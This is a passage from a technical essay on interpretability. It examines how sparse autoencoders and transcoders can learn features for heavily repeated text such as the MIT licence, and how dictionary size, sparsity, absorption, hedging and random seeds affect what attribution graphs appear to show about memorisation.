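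Another proposal is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers, though this could make a CLT learn spurious features for layers that do little. A third is to reward features whose activations follow those of the model's neurons, which would tie the dictionary to the model's internal states as well as its outputs.

The remaining proposal limits how far a feature can write, for instance to the next five layers. This would also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. A CLT for an 80-layer model needs 3,240 decoder matrices if every layer can write to itself and all later ones, and about 400 with a window of five. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tried windows of different widths on crosscoders that reconstruct the residual stream. The loss changed steadily with the width and no width stood out as best, but they measured only loss and compute, not faithfulness. A window leaves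 the discount in place for the layers inside it. In Gemma it would at least stop a feature in layer 0 from writing directly to layer 22, so the CLT would need features in the layers between. Those could be the verb features or a chain of licence-specific features that pass the same lookup along.

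## How repeated text produces memorisation features in the dictionary

A dictionary can contain a feature for the MIT licence even if the model has nothing that corresponds to it. Dictionaries, like language models, are trained on text, and licences, cookie notices and other boilerplate are among the most repeated texts on the web. If a passage appears often enough in its training data, a dictionary can learn a feature for it, whether or not the model processes that passage differently from other text. An attribution graph that includes this feature then looks like evidence that the model memorised the passage.

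Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this in a network simple enough to understand completely. The work involves no language model or text. He calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like early experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

### An absolute-value network and one repeated input

The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two ReLU neurons for every input xᵢ:

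yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 0.4, and the output is 0.4. Each input affects only its own output. Olah defined the network by this formula and did not train it, so it can't have memorised anything.

He then trained transcoders to predict y from x. Each xᵢ was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. On these inputs the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own neurons, with one feature for each sign of each input. Next, he replaced some of the random inputs with copies of a single point:

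p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …]

At 5% copies, a level at which memorisation is only marginal, the transcoder learned a new feature, whose contribution to the output is

p · ReLU(s(p · x) − b)

The product p · x adds up the first three inputs, and s and b are learned constants. With s = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature fires only if the three inputs add up to more than 2. On p they add up to 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes [1, 1, 1, 0, …], which is the correct answer. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The transcoder also kept a feature for each of the three inputs, but these had rotated so that they no longer fired on p, where the single datapoint feature replaced them.

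To detect datapoint features, Olah measures how much better a feature explains p as a whole than it explains any one of p's three parts:

m = ReLU(w · p̂ − max(w₁, w₂, w₃))

Here w is what the feature writes when the input is p, and p̂ is p scaled to length 1. A feature that writes all of p scores √3 − 1 = 0.73. A feature that writes only the first output scores zero, because its w · p̂ of 0.58 is below its maximum of 1. The measure is crude, as Olah says, and works only if we already know what the general features should be.

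Olah varied the share of copies and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that the amount of memorisation depended on their product. Memorisation requires both, but more of one can make up for less of the other.

### What a dedicated feature saves

The dependence on a product follows from what a datapoint feature saves. Suppose that a passage produces nearly the same vector each time it occurs, and that the dictionary needs k general features to reconstruct this vector. A dedicated feature replaces k active features with one, which saves k − 1 activations per occurrence. If the passage occurs r times in the dictionary's training data and each active feature incurs a penalty of λ, the total saving is

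λ · r · (k − 1)

The general features must also stop firing on the passage, which makes them less accurate on other inputs. In the toy problem, a feature for x₁ that stays off at p has to respond negatively to x₂ or x₃, so it will sometimes be wrong when x₁ is active together with either of them. If C is the extra error from these adjustments, the dedicated feature is worthwhile when λ · r · (k − 1) exceeds C. As long as C doesn't depend much on r or λ, only their product matters, as in Olah's experiment.

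In this example, which uses an invented figure, a transcoder's training text contains many copies of a licence, and we look at one token of the licence. Adjusting the general features would add 1,500 units of error over the whole training set.

| Copies (r) | Penalty (λ) | General features needed (k) | Saving | Datapoint feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 12 | 2,200 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 12 | 1,100 | no |
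| 1,000 | 0.2 | 12 | 2,200 | yes |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 4 | 600 | no |

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the language model memorised the licence. A more complete version would also include what else the feature could have represented, since the dictionary has a limited number of features.

The saving applies to only one token, because a feature always writes in the same direction and so can't supply a different output at each step of a recitation. A dictionary that memorised a 32-token passage in this way might need a separate datapoint feature for nearly every token. An analyst tracing the whole recitation would then find passage-specific features throughout, and could take them as especially strong evidence that the model contains a lookup table.

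The strength of the incentive depends on how the dictionary enforces sparsity. The formula counts active features, as the tanh penalty roughly does once activations are large. An L1 penalty instead sums the sizes of the activations. If all decoder vectors have length 1, three general features with activation 1 incur a penalty of 3λ on p, while the datapoint feature needs an activation of √3 and incurs 1.73λ. The datapoint feature therefore lowers the L1 penalty by 1.27λ, compared with 2λ under the formula. A TopK dictionary has no penalty to reduce, but a datapoint feature frees k − 1 of its limited places for other features that reduce the remaining error.

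### Common phrases in GPT-2's dictionaries

Dictionaries for real language models show signs of this incentive. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied how a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small handles n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. They used ordinary web text and did not test recited passages. Many n-grams in their corpus are over a million times more common than a typical one. The SAEs reconstructed more common n-grams more accurately and with fewer features. A dictionary that cuts down on active features where they recur most often would behave this way.

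Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, two thirds of the way through the model, they tried to predict which tokens would activate each feature. Single tokens activated 76% of the features. For 39% of these, the prediction matched the token with the strongest effect, and for 66% it matched at least one token. A minority of the layer's features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

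Such features may still describe GPT-2 accurately. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model only the last three tokens of a text, its activations were generally close to those for the full text, even in late layers, so recent tokens account for much of what an SAE has to reconstruct. But the number of features specific to a phrase depends on how often the phrase appears in the SAE's training text, as well as on GPT-2.

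As a remedy, Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table to the SAE, which supplies a learned vector for each token:

x̂ = Dz + c + L(t)

where L(t) is the table's entry for the current token t. The other features then no longer have to reconstruct the token itself. Fewer than 5% of them responded to any single token, and the SAE achieved the same reconstruction with about 25% fewer active features. The table covers only single tokens, so it would not prevent a feature for a whole clause of a licence. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending it to longer n-grams.

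Transcoders also learn features for common phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched for features that detect 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For 75.6% of the phrases, the selected transcoder feature fired on the phrase in its top-activating text. The figure for individual neurons was close to zero. They are unsure to what extent the model really represents the phrases for which only the transcoder has a feature. The neuron result doesn't settle this, because superposition could spread a phrase over many neurons.

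SAEs may be worse than transcoders at recovering what a model computes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a testbed with known features. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match), and the SAE's had 0.465. The paper attributes this gap to the SAE receiving its target as input, which lets it reconstruct the target from convenient directions that the computation doesn't use. However, the transcoder's match was also imperfect, and the comparison did not vary how often inputs repeated.

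### When the model itself has memorised the passage

A datapoint feature can also be a correct description. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied a small trained network that does memorise its inputs. Each input has 10,000 features, of which about ten are active. The network compresses the input into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

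h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

What the network learns depends on the number of training examples, T. With few examples, the compressed training examples lie at the corners of a regular polygon with T corners, while the columns of W, which show where the network puts each feature, look disordered. The network represents each example with its own direction and largely does not represent the features that make up the examples. With many examples, five features form a pentagon and the network represents almost none of the others. Between these two extremes, error on new data rises and then falls as T increases, a pattern called double descent.

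To measure how much of the compressed space an example has to itself, Henighan and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is the compressed example and ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The denominator grows with the number of other examples that point in similar directions. For a regular polygon in two dimensions, D is 2/T, so each of six memorised examples has a dimensionality of one third.

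Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the main result, added repeated examples. When one of 30,000 training examples appeared five times, it displaced one of the five general features. Two or three copies had no such effect. He also estimated how many copies are necessary. If N is the number of possible features and each is active with probability q, a given feature occurs about Tq times in the data. One example contains about Nq active features, so R copies of it contain RNq. Memorising the example reduces the error more than learning a general feature if RNq exceeds Tq, which gives

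R > T/N

up to a constant. His experiments fitted this for larger values of T/N, with a constant of about 0.4, while for smaller values the network needed more copies than the formula predicts.

In Jermyn's estimate for the network, as in the one for the dictionary, the benefit of memorising a repeated input is the number of copies multiplied by roughly the number of features active in it. A licence common enough for the model to memorise is therefore also likely to get a datapoint feature in a dictionary trained on similar text. Finding datapoint features mostly for frequently copied passages doesn't show whether they come from memorisation by the model or by the dictionary, because we would expect the same pattern in either case.

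### Separating the model's memory from the dictionary's

Retraining the dictionary without the passage would reveal little about whether repetition caused the passage's datapoint feature. A feature that fires only on the passage would disappear whatever its cause, because the dictionary would have no examples from which to learn it. Reducing the number of copies is a slightly better test. If a datapoint feature still forms when the dictionary's training text contains only a few copies, repetition in that text is an unlikely cause, but if the feature disappears, the result is ambiguous.

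Researchers could run a more informative control by writing a new licence that the model has never seen and adding it to the dictionary's training text as often as the real one appears. If both licences get datapoint features, such features are not evidence that the model memorised anything. If only the real one gets them, the difference probably comes from the model, provided that the two texts are similar in length and style.

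Researchers could also train a dictionary on a model with random weights, which cannot have memorised any text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using SAEs for Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe what activates each feature, then tested how well it could use the description to recognise activating tokens. In the larger models, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones, so readable features can arise from the structure of text alone.

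Features from the random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The experiment used general text, so it does not show whether a random model would also produce a feature for a long passage. If a dictionary trained on a random copy of Gemma had a feature specific to the MIT licence, repetition in the text would be enough to explain the feature.

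Small networks can also be tested for memorisation without a dictionary. Olah applied a version of the dimensionality measure to a network with 512 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. This version searches for the direction in which an example stands out most from the rest, instead of using the direction of hᵢ itself. A few training images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to be strange outliers. He calls the evidence that the network had memorised them "far from conclusive", though he finds the idea tempting. To apply the test to repeated text, researchers would first have to remove duplicates, because R identical copies can't score above 1/R each.

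### Matching the Jacobian

Changing the input slightly also tests whether a dictionary's outputs change in the same way as its model's. In the absolute-value problem, the network and the datapoint feature (s = 1, b = 2) both give [1, 1, 1] for the first three outputs on p. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the network gives [0.9, 1, 1], but the feature gives [0.9, 0.9, 0.9] because it depends on the sum of the inputs.

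The Jacobian collects these responses in a table of how much each output changes with each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two tables are:

| | Network: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Datapoint feature: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared differences between the two tables to the transcoder's training loss:

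‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In this example the term is 6, although the output error is zero. If a model really had memorised p, its own Jacobian could contain the same links between inputs, and the penalty would then put less pressure on the transcoder to drop the feature.

Computing the whole table for a language model would be very expensive. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B reads and writes vectors of 2,560 numbers, so its MLP's Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and penalises

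‖J(MLP)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

Averaged over many random vectors, this is proportional to the full difference, and it takes little compute. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder can reduce the penalty without becoming more faithful, a problem known as gradient masking. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(100x − 99.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x = 1, so its L1 penalty is tiny, but a small change in x changes the activation 100 times as much. Features like this can correct the Jacobian while contributing almost nothing to the output. Olah found that a tanh penalty helps significantly, because it comes closer to counting active features. He also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

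Because of superposition, a transcoder that matches the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also help represent other features. Olah expects that when the feature is active, the Jacobian will contain one strong component for it and nine weak ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten components would reproduce interference as well as the feature.

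The Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the MLPs they replace poorly. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the two in Anthropic's 18-layer test model in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, and found that the similarity seemed to decline as transcoders grew. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP can respond to many more. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the MLP and a transcoder. Features that closely copy a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. A datapoint feature created by repeated text would probably be among the remaining features, but so are many features unrelated to memorisation, so a low similarity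 is not enough to identify one.

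## Dictionary size and sparsity: which memorised passages get their own feature

Dictionary size limits how many patterns can have their own feature, so even a heavily repeated passage gets a datapoint feature only if the dictionary has room for one. L0 limits how many features can combine to reconstruct one token. The evidence on the effects of these settings comes from place names, spelling tasks, molecules and ordinary web text, not from recited passages, so the implications for memorisation are inferences.

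### How common a pattern has to be

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it did not fire once in ten million tokens. The share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million live features.

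To find out which concepts had a feature, the researchers gave Claude a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude then described what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude can list all the London boroughs, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

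Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

The table applies this rule to several sizes. The first two sizes are common for small open models and are far below the range in which the researchers tested the rule.

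| Live features | Occurrences needed per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | about 62,500 |
| 65,000 | about 15,400 |
| 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 12 million | about 83 |

If the rule also held for passages, a licence with 5,000 copies per billion tokens would have its own feature in a dictionary of one million features but not in one of 65,000. The rule may not hold exactly, because the researchers tested single-word concepts. A passage might need fewer copies to get its own feature, since a datapoint feature can replace several active features at once.

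This could mislead someone who compares a famous licence with a rarely copied passage that the model recites equally well. In a medium-sized dictionary, only the licence might have its own feature. The graphs would then suggest that the model looks up the licence and assembles the other passage from general parts, even if it handles both the same way.

A dictionary can represent a concept without giving it its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Their results also can't show whether a concept needs to be common in the SAEs' training data or in Claude's to get a feature. They trained the SAEs on text much like Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAEs was probably also rare for Claude.

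### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts that smaller ones already cover into several features, which is called feature splitting. The smallest SAE for Claude had one "San Francisco" feature, the next had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest, so larger dictionaries add new concepts as well as finer versions of old ones.

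Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case of splitting in an SAE with 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier for each letter on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

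They don't regard splitting as a problem in itself, because the resulting features are still easy to identify. However, it would change the labels in a graph of a recited licence. A "legal text" feature might split into features for contracts, court rulings and software licences, and only the last would fire. The software licence feature could make the same contribution to the next token as the "legal text" feature did, but the graph would look more specific to the licence.

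### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs where it should, and a more specific feature fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues studied this with a spelling task because the correct answer is always known. Their prompts gave a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They recorded Gemma's activations at that word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from them. For each letter, they looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe. They tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features, and none identified first letters as accurately as the probe.

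One SAE for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, shows why. Its feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "s" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on " short", although Gemma can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with s" to the residual stream.

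Ablating feature 1085, the "short" feature, affected Gemma's answer for " short" far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared, which shows that the feature carried the information about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose a general feature has direction g and a specific one has direction s, at right angles to g, and that the specific one occurs only together with the general one. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of SAEs in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

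general feature: reads g − δs, writes g

specific feature: reads s, writes s + δg

Every value of δ gives a perfect reconstruction. When both concepts are present, the general feature has an activation of 1 − δ, and the specific feature supplies the missing δg. The average sum of activations is

p(both) · (2 − δ) + p(general only)

If the general and specific features are both present on 1% of tokens and the general one alone on 4%, the sum falls from 0.06 without absorption to 0.05 with full absorption. Training therefore favours full absorption, even though the general feature then doesn't fire on the tokens where the specific one does.

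Recited text fits this condition unusually well. The phrase "sublicense, and/or" in the MIT licence always appears with a list of verbs, legal language and a discussion of software. A feature for the phrase could therefore absorb all the general features otherwise active there. Someone who saw that the verb-list feature was inactive could wrongly conclude that the model does not use its verb circuits in the licence, when the dictionary has only moved their contribution into the phrase's feature.

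Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model where the general feature varied in strength, Chanin and colleagues found that it still fired alongside the specific one, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1.00. When the general feature's true strength fell to 0.75, it did not fire. In an attribution graph, a partly absorbed feature would appear to contribute little, and pruning might remove it.

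Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general features don't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. The verb features in the licence graph are in later layers and come from transcoders, so these results don't show whether absorption affects them, though it is one possible reason they missed some verb lists.

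### One licence phrase in three dictionaries

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that, just before " sell" in the licence, one MLP in the model writes

5v + 3g + 2m

Here v is a direction that promotes present-tense verbs, g promotes words common in legal texts about software, and m is specific to this licence. The three directions are at right angles, and each unit along any of them adds 1 to the score of " sell", for a total of 10. We train three per-layer transcoders of different sizes on this MLP.

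| Dictionary size | Active features and what they write | Error node | Apparent mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | verb lists: 5v; legal text: 3g | 2m | general circuits |
| 60,000 | verbs in lists of permissions: 5v + 1m; software licences: 3g + 0.5m | 0.5m | specialised circuits |
| 4 million | this phrase of the licence: 5v + 3g + 2m | 0 | lookup table |

With the smallest dictionary, general features supply 8 of the 10 points. The part specific to the licence is too rare to have a feature, so it ends up in the error node. An analyst who ignored the error node would find no memorisation.

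In the middle dictionary, the general features have split into narrower ones, and those that fire here include some of the licence-specific direction. They contribute 9.5 points, and one could describe them as either general legal grammar or partial memorisation.

The largest dictionary has a feature for the phrase itself. General features for verb lists and legal text still fire on other documents, but the phrase feature has absorbed them here. It supplies all 10 points, so the graph looks like a lookup table. The model and its output are the same in all three rows.

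A stricter sparsity setting can have a similar effect without any change in size. If the 60,000-feature dictionary had a much lower L0, training would more strongly favour replacing the two active features with one.

Ablation would give different results too. Removing the verb feature lowers the score of " sell" from 10 to 5 in the smallest dictionary and to 4 in the middle one, while removing the phrase feature lowers it to 0. If the runner-up's score is fixed at 4.5, the model still recites the passage in the first case but not in the other two.

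We could recover the shared component by splitting the phrase feature's output into its parts, much as Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature. Half of the phrase feature's contribution lies along v, so the verb component is present whichever dictionary we use. But this describes only the MLP's output, not how the neurons produce it. One set of neurons might respond to the phrase and write the whole vector, or separate sets might each write a part. To distinguish these cases, we would have to change the surrounding text and see whether the verb component persists when the licence-specific one disappears.

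### Do larger dictionaries contain the smaller ones?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary only describes the same features in more detail. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

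Novel features tended to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature of the smaller SAE, so the researchers used 0.7 as the cut-off. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest.

One of the 657 features fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's reconstruction error is 2.70 where this feature is inactive and 3.29 where it is active. The larger SAE's error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary's error is therefore especially large on text for which the larger one has a phrase feature. The invented licence example has the same pattern, although "make sure" is a common phrase and not a recited passage.

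Other features of the larger SAEs each resembled several features of the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Colour and shape are independent, so features can merge even when one does not imply the other.

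To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each vector. It broke down an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the breakdowns are incomplete. Still, applying a meta-SAE to a licence-phrase feature would be an easy way to check whether that feature contains general components for verbs and legal text. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the correct set of features, and recommend trying several.

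In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) compared dictionary sizes in a six-layer model that generates drug-like molecules as strings of characters. They trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features and counted a feature as recovered if a larger SAE had one with a cosine similarity to it above 0.9.

| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 2,048 to 8,192 |
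|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 22.7% | 46.6% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 82.0% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 74.2% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 60.7% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 52.8% | 26.7% |

For the step from 4,096 to 8,192 features, Varadi and colleagues highlight a recovery rate of over 80% in early processing and 55 to 65% in deeper layers, but only layer 1 exceeds 80%. When the dictionary grows fourfold, the last layer retains about a quarter of the smaller dictionary's features. The very first layer also has low recovery, so the results don't support a general rule that early features are stable.

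They also tested how much the features depend on a molecule's exact spelling. The same molecule can be written as several valid strings, depending on which atom comes first. In the last layer, the sets of active features for two such strings overlapped by 0.60 in the smallest dictionary and 0.22 in the largest, where 1 means identical sets. In the first layer, the overlap rose from 0.94 to 0.99.

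The last-layer result resembles what we would expect if phrase features replaced general ones as a dictionary grew. However, training used only one standard spelling of each molecule, so the alternative strings were new to the model. The researchers also didn't select molecules that the model had memorised.

More features do not guarantee a more faithful reconstruction either. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B. At the same L0, SAEs with about 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than those with about 16,000. He, Wang and colleagues suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test this.

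### Feature hedging and the wrong L0

Making the dictionary smaller to avoid absorption leads to a different error, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the feature it learns often mixes in part of the other. Unlike absorption, which results from the sparsity penalty, hedging results from the reconstruction error.

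In one of their toy cases, an SAE has a single feature. Its input is a general direction alone 30% of the time, and the general direction plus a specific one 10% of the time. Let θ be the angle by which the SAE's feature tilts from the general direction towards the specific one. The average squared error is then

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

The error is 0.10 with no tilt and reaches its minimum, 0.07, when the feature tilts by about 17 degrees. The tilt slightly increases the error when the general direction occurs alone, but greatly reduces it when both directions occur. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because the specific direction never occurs without the general one, so tilting doesn't make the feature fire more often.

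Hedging can put memorised content into a feature that looks general. In a small dictionary, a verb-list feature might also include a little of the licence-specific direction, so ablating it would remove part of the memory along with the grammar. This effect is probably small for a single passage. In the same toy case, if the licence accounted for only 1% of the verb lists, the best tilt would be about 0.6 degrees. Hedging is more likely to mix broad features that often occur together, such as legal language and lists of verbs.

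Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language-model SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, then continuing to train both the extended version and the original. If an old feature had contained part of a new one, its decoder vector should shift along the new feature's direction as that part moves out. They subtracted the shift expected along random directions. For Gemma 2 2B, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features. Every SAE showed some hedging, but it was far stronger in those with 4,096 features or fewer.

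L0 influenced hedging less than size did, although very low values increased hedging in one type of SAE. L0 had a clearer effect in the first-letter experiments, where letter features in low-L0 SAEs rarely fired on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones. Raising L0 made the features catch more of the right tokens but also fire on more wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. *A is for Absorption* warns against treating these values as optimal, since the best L0 varied by letter. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) claims more broadly that SAEs learn incorrect features when L0 is set incorrectly.

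The transcoders that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had an L0 well below both ranges. They had less to reconstruct than an SAE for the whole residual stream, so the lower L0 doesn't make them too sparse. But it is a reason to repeat a licence graph at a higher L0 before concluding that a general feature is absent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent absorption. The training loss covers the full dictionary and also several smaller ones nested inside it:

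Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. With nested sizes of 2,000, 10,000 and 60,000, for example, the first 2,000 features must reconstruct every input on their own. A verb-list feature among them must still fire on the licence text, even if a later phrase feature also fires there, because the smallest reconstruction excludes the phrase feature.

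However, the inner levels are very small dictionaries, and small dictionaries produce hedging. *Feature Hedging* therefore describes Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for hedging. In that paper, adjusting each level's weight in the loss improved the balance, but both problems remained.

Matryoshka training could also affect conclusions about a recited passage. If the model recognises the licence in one step and writes 5v + 3g + 2m, the inner level would still need general features to reconstruct 5v and 3g, and a later phrase feature would add 2m. The graph would then show general circuits with a small memorised correction, even though the model had used a lookup. When a graph looks like a lookup table, comparing it with one from a Matryoshka dictionary is therefore useful but not conclusive.

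### A hundred autoencoders that agreed on attention heads

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, found that dictionary size and sparsity made little difference when they used SAEs to identify which attention heads in GPT-2 small take part in a task. One of their prompts is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", where the answer is "Sam". In the control version, a third person does the giving, so there is no single correct answer.

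They trained each SAE on the head outputs from ten prompts. For every head and prompt, they kept only the index of the most active feature. A head counted as part of the circuit if many of its indices appeared with the real prompts but never with the controls. They then compared the result with circuits other researchers had already worked out.

They repeated this with 100 SAEs that differed in size and sparsity penalty. As both settings increased, accuracy did not drop significantly on the name task or on a task about documenting code. It fell slightly on a third task, which asks for a year later than a given one.

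This is consistent with the results on splitting and absorption, because the method does not use the features' meanings. Suppose a head's most active feature is number 12 on all the real prompts and number 40 on the controls. In a larger SAE, feature 12 might split into features 7, 88 and 91. The head still responds differently to the two sets of prompts, so it stays in the circuit. It would also stay if a specific feature absorbed the general one.

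The method also largely avoids the coverage problem. The SAEs were trained only on prompts from the task, so they did not need to use features for patterns in other web text.

For recited text, this suggests that a claim such as "these attention heads help recite the licence" could still hold if the dictionary size changed. O'Neill and Bui did not test recitation, and adapting their method to it would require controls, such as reworded licences that the model has not memorised. Even then, the result would not show whether the heads retrieve a stored phrase or pass on general information about grammar and legal text. Telling these apart depends on what the features represent, which varies with dictionary size.

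## Which features return when the dictionary is retrained, and how many are neurons

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. A feature for a recited passage might therefore appear with one seed but not another, even if the architecture, size, sparsity and training text stay the same. The research on seeds uses general text, so applying it to recited passages is an inference.

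### Nine dictionaries from the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained every SAE on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

Two SAEs were compared by pairing each feature in one with exactly one feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. This was done once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

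Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly with more seeds, and the trend suggested that it would not reach zero.

Many of the unshared features are still interpretable. One fires on articles and other common words in formal legal text, including disclaimers and licensing terms. A language model's description of this feature scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. The feature paired with it in the second SAE has a similarity of only 0.27 and responds to punctuation and short connecting words. Someone using the first SAE to study how a model recites a licence might report the legal feature as part of the mechanism, but someone using the second SAE could not find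 it.

Larger dictionaries and those with more active features had less overlap when retrained, while longer training increased the overlap. Features that rarely fired were the least likely to return, although some unshared features fired more often than shared ones.

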